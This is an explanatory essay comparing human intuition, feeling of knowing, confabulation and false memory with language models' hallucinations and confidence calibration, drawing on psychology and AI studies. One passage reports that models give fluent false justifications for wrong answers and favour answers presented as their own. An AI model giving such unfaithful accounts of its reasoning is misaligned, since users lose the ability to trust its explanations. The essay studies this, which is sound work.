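Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In a 2023 talk introducing language models, Andrej Karpathy said that they had only System 1. The comparison is reasonable because a standard language model does about the same amount of computation for each token, whether the question is easy or hard. It can do more computation before a difficult word only by writing more tokens first.

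Models have also made mistakes typical of human intuition. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. According to Kahneman and Klein, about half the students at top American universities get this wrong, and up to 90% at less selective ones. Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) gave puzzles of this kind to a series of OpenAI models. As the models grew, they gave more of the tempting wrong answers, but the ChatGPT models mostly answered correctly. These models often wrote out their work, but they still did well when the researchers prevented this.

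A hunch and a model's answer look alike from the outside. Both complete a pattern from partial cues and produce a single answer without the alternatives. Kahneman and Klein write that people have no inner marker that separates correct intuitions from faulty ones, and that a strong feeling of confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

Human judgment varies, just as a model can give three different birthdays for the same person in three attempts. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from the test profiles of 861 patients whether each was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians themselves, because a formula produces the same result for the same profile every time.

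Taking a model's most common answer from many samples can help for a similar reason, but only if the model has some information about the answer, as the clinicians had about their patients. If a person's birthday was not in the training data, repeated sampling does not help.

More thought doesn't help with a question like a stranger's birthday either, because neither a person nor a model can work out the answer by reasoning. By contrast, someone who doubts that the ball costs 10 cents can check the sum, and so can a model that writes out its reasoning.

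### The feeling of knowing

A person who can't recall an answer often senses whether it is in memory. Joseph Hart tested this feeling of knowing in 1965. He asked people general-knowledge questions, and when they couldn't answer, he asked whether they would recognize the answer if they saw it. They then took a multiple-choice test, and of the questions they had failed to answer, they did better on those whose answers they had expected to recognize.

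In 1993, Asher Koriat studied what gives people the feeling of knowing something. People memorized short strings of letters, tried to recall them, and rated their chances of recognizing the right string. They gave higher ratings when more letters came to mind, even when the letters were wrong. The ratings were still useful because most of the recalled letters were right. Koriat argued that people can't inspect their memories directly, so they judge by how much comes to mind.

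The feeling of knowing therefore seems similar to the familiarity signals researchers have found inside models. Both are useful on average but can go wrong in the same way. Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Karpathy with a paper he didn't write, apparently because his name was familiar. A person who has read a lot about Karpathy, but not the titles of his papers, might make the same mistake.

People tend to show doubt without trying. In Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer gives as examples a furrowed brow and a slow answer. In a model's reply, an expression of doubt is just more text, and training has to connect that text to the model's internal uncertainty.

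That connection can be weak. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that giving a model a role, such as an expert, could change its stated confidence while its accuracy stayed about the same. Asking for the confidence rating separately from the answer reduced overconfidence and made the ratings vary with difficulty more like people's ratings do.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that developers should train models for "faithful uncertainty". A model trained this way would say "I'm confident" only if it would probably give the same answer when asked again, and would express doubt if it would probably give a conflicting one. Adding the same doubtful phrase to every reply wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

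This is a more modest aim than making every answer true, since a model only has to report its own uncertainty. If it worked, DeepSeek-V3 would have presented its three dates for Kalai's birthday as guesses. It would not help with an error that a model repeats every time, which Yona and colleagues call an "honest mistake".

### Holding back and paying for mistakes

A person can have a hunch without voicing it. A fire commander mentally tests a plan before giving the order, and a doctor may suspect a disease and run a test before naming it. A model that answers directly has no equivalent stage, because the tokens it produces are the answer. Reasoning models, however, can write down a candidate answer, look for problems and leave it out of the final reply. The old comparison with System 1 therefore fits them much less well, though they can also use the extra text to justify a bad guess.

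People's caution depends heavily on the consequences of a mistake and how soon they find out about it. Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to make judgments outside their field, and connect this with clear feedback and direct consequences for error. Stockbrokers and intelligence analysts, whose long-term forecasts get slow and ambiguous feedback, are more prone to overconfidence.

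Penalizing errors in training can make a model more cautious, but after release, other people bear the consequences of its errors. When a court imposes sanctions over invented cases, the lawyers have to pay. The error doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model could make up the same case for the next user.

### False answers that people believe

A person with a hunch is usually somewhat aware that it could be wrong. People make some errors without that awareness, and these are often more like a model's confident falsehoods.

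In medicine, confabulation is a false account that a patient gives sincerely. It occurs in some people with Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder usually caused by severe vitamin B1 deficiency, and after certain injuries to the frontal lobes. If asked about yesterday, a patient who has spent weeks in the hospital might describe a day at the office. The story may be a real memory from another time.

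Memory loss alone doesn't produce confabulation, since many people with amnesia say that they can't remember. Most explanations of confabulation add a failure to check or suppress what comes to mind. Similarly, a model that invents a birthday both lacks the date and fails to abstain. But a patient who confabulates has lost an ability that healthy people have, whereas a base model never learned to decline when it lacks a fact.

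Healthy people can also have false memories. Roediger and McDermott (1995) read people lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream", and asked them to write down the words they remembered, without guessing. Each list left out a closely related word, in this case "sleep", but people wrote down the missing word for about 40% of the lists in one experiment and 55% in another. Many said they clearly remembered hearing it. A model that said Barack Obama was born in Chicago would be making a similar error, because he is associated with the city but was not born there. Repeating the question is unlikely to expose either error.

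In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues (2005), people looked at pairs of photographs of faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead. People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing details found only in the face they had rejected, such as earrings. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

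Language models can also produce reasons for an answer after the fact. In tests by Zhang, Press and colleagues, ChatGPT and GPT-4 supported wrong answers with false claims that they could often recognize as false when asked separately. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran a test similar to the photograph trick. They presented the same answer as either the user's or the model's own, and models trusted it more when it was presented as their own.

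These parallels concern behavior, and similar errors can have very different causes. But they show that people, too, can give fluent, sincere explanations that are false. They also cast doubt on the idea that a person always knows when they are guessing.

### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

The popular names for these errors suggest different causes. "Hallucination" suggests that the model perceives something that isn't there, but a closed-book question gives it nothing to perceive. "Confabulation" suggests a gap in memory, which fits when a model invents a birthday but fits less well when it repeats a misconception from its training data, because the memory isn't missing. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by using "confabulation" only for wrong answers that change for arbitrary reasons.

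Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue for the term "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. As The Decoder explains their argument, a liar says something he believes is false and wants others to believe it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Hicks and colleagues distinguish "soft" bullshit, which requires only this indifference, from "hard" bullshit, in which the speaker also tries to mislead people about what he is doing. They consider ChatGPT at least a soft bullshitter. They also object that "hallucination" makes false answers sound like a malfunction, when the program produces true answers the same way.

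The argument fits pretraining well, because pretraining rewards a true birthday over a plausible false one only if the true one appears in the text. It fits some assistants less well. If a model has learned to decline unfamiliar questions, its replies depend partly on whether it has the answer, so it is not completely indifferent to truth. Hicks and colleagues could reply that the model still has no concern for truth, only a habit that happens to favor it. The dispute would then be about what counts as concern, which measuring error rates won't settle.

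Other writers avoid the psychological terms. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, trace factual mistakes to the way chatbots detect probabilistic patterns in training data, and "mistakes" is an adequate word for them. *New sources of inaccuracy?* treats AI hallucinations as a distinct form of misinformation because the system has no intent to deceive. Its example is Google's AI Overview, which in 2025 presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. This differs from inventing a birthday because the system repeated a false story that already existed.

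Yona and colleagues would redefine a hallucination as a *confident* error, so a wrong date offered as a guess would not count. This definition rewards honest wording, but a developer could also lower a model's hallucination rate without making any more of its answers correct. Anyone comparing rates would need to know which definition was used.

"Hallucination" will probably remain the usual word. It does little harm if people use it only to name the false statement, not to explain how it arose.

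### Confidence before and after a task

Several experiments have given people and models the same tests of confidence. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) had both guess what 20 quick sketches showed in a game like Pictionary. The players estimated their scores before the main round and again after it, without learning the right answers. The table gives averages for 164 people and for 30 runs of each model.

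| Player | Correct guesses | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

People were slightly overconfident, but playing the game reduced the average error in their estimates from 2.95 sketches to 2.36. ChatGPT's estimates were more accurate than people's before the game, with an average error of 1.47, but less accurate afterward, at 3.67. Gemini got almost every sketch wrong and then raised its estimate.

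Cash and colleagues attribute the difference to the cues that people and models can use. People can judge a task by its content, by the circumstances and by their own experience of doing it, such as how easily an answer came to mind. The researchers presume that models lack the last cue because they have no feelings of ease or difficulty.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Players also rated their confidence in each guess, and those ratings separated right guesses from wrong ones about equally well for people (AUROC 0.79), ChatGPT (0.76) and Gemini (0.74), although Gemini had very few right guesses to separate. ChatGPT and people also tended to be more confident about the same words. ChatGPT's ratings may have reflected general information about which words are easy to draw, or they may have reflected its uncertainty about each sketch, which a model can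 signal internally without feeling difficulty.

Another possible cause of the rise in the later estimates is that the model gave more weight to its own guesses, 20 of which were in the conversation by then. Giving a model the same guesses under someone else's name would test this.

People had no clear advantage in predicting future events. Over part of the 2023 American football season, they picked 60.6% of winners and ChatGPT-3.5 picked 66.4%. ChatGPT's estimate of its own success rate was off by an average of 9 percentage points, compared with 16 for people. Neither could tell which of its picks were safer, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Kahneman and Klein's work would lead us to expect this when cues are weak.

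Models can also do well at more expert judgments. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, neuroscientists and models had to tell the real abstract of a study from a version with altered results. Both were more often right when they were more confident. The researchers calculated a model's confidence from the difference in how predictable the two versions were to it, so the model didn't have to state its confidence. They call both groups calibrated, but the result shows only that confidence helps rank answers by how likely they are to be right.

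The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* likewise reports that high stated confidence usually goes with correct answers in both people and models, and that both are overconfident. It adds that models may also fail to communicate uncertainty they have. The Pictionary test used models from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence about current ones. But the test suggests that where people have an advantage, it comes less from spotting doubtful answers than from drawing the right conclusion from them afterwards.

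### How people judge a model's answers

A reader who can't see a model's uncertainty has to judge from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people do this. Participants read a model's answer and explanation and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. Their estimates matched the model's actual accuracy much less closely than its own token probabilities did, mostly because participants trusted the answers too much. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers' accuracy better.

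This is encouraging for faithful uncertainty, because the model already contains some of the information that readers lack. It also suggests why a confident tone does harm. People have long practice at interpreting signs of doubt in one another, but a model's fluent text may lack those signs. Cash and colleagues cite an experiment by Colombatto and Fleming in which people attributed more confidence to an AI system than to a person who gave the same response.

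In a 2026 study at Radboud University in the Netherlands, users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

The two systems differed in both style and accuracy, so equal ratings could mean that users marked one down for its mistakes and the other, by about as much, for its style. The ratings therefore don't show that users missed all the errors or that accuracy made no difference to them. Even so, equal ratings are a poor guide for training. If developers reward the replies users like best, a model could gain as much from better phrasing as from fewer errors.

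McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that researchers in the United States found a related effect. The more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". A conversational manner reduced people's usual suspicion that a machine lacks human judgment. Options for verifying the information helped restore some skepticism.

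A detailed and well-organized answer from a person often reflects knowledge, because it is hard to write one without any. A language model can write one about almost anything, so readers who take detail and organization as signs of knowledge are relying on a cue that, in Kahneman and Klein's terms, has lost much of its validity.

### Differences that training can narrow

Training is already narrowing the difference in how people and models express doubt. GPT-5-mini can now hold back a guess, though far from perfectly. When Kalai and colleagues let it abstain instead of telling it to guess, it gave about a quarter fewer correct answers and nearly three-quarters fewer false ones.

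Yona and colleagues doubt that models can go much further with abstention without withholding many correct answers. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 75 of every 100 questions right. With an AUROC of 0.71, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce the false ones from 25 to 5. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%. The share becomes small only at 0.95 or above, and they found no method that reaches this level on questions requiring a lot of knowledge.

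People and models both have limited ability to tell good guesses from bad ones, although how limited varies with the task. In the Pictionary game, people's AUROC of 0.79 was no better than that of many methods for detecting false answers from models. A person who wanted never to be wrong would, like a model, have to leave many correct answers unsaid.

A deeper difference is how people and models learn from mistakes. A person who gives a wrong date in public may remember it for years and be more careful with dates in general. A correction can change a model's replies while it stays in the conversation or in notes that the product saves, but it usually doesn't change the model's parameters. Developers can collect such corrections for later training. What the model learns then depends on which examples the developers choose, and the next version learns it rather than the one that made the mistake.

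When someone is asked for a stranger's birthday, usually no date comes to mind, and "I don't know" reports that. A base model, by contrast, always gives some probability to possible dates, so it has to learn in post-training when not to answer with one.
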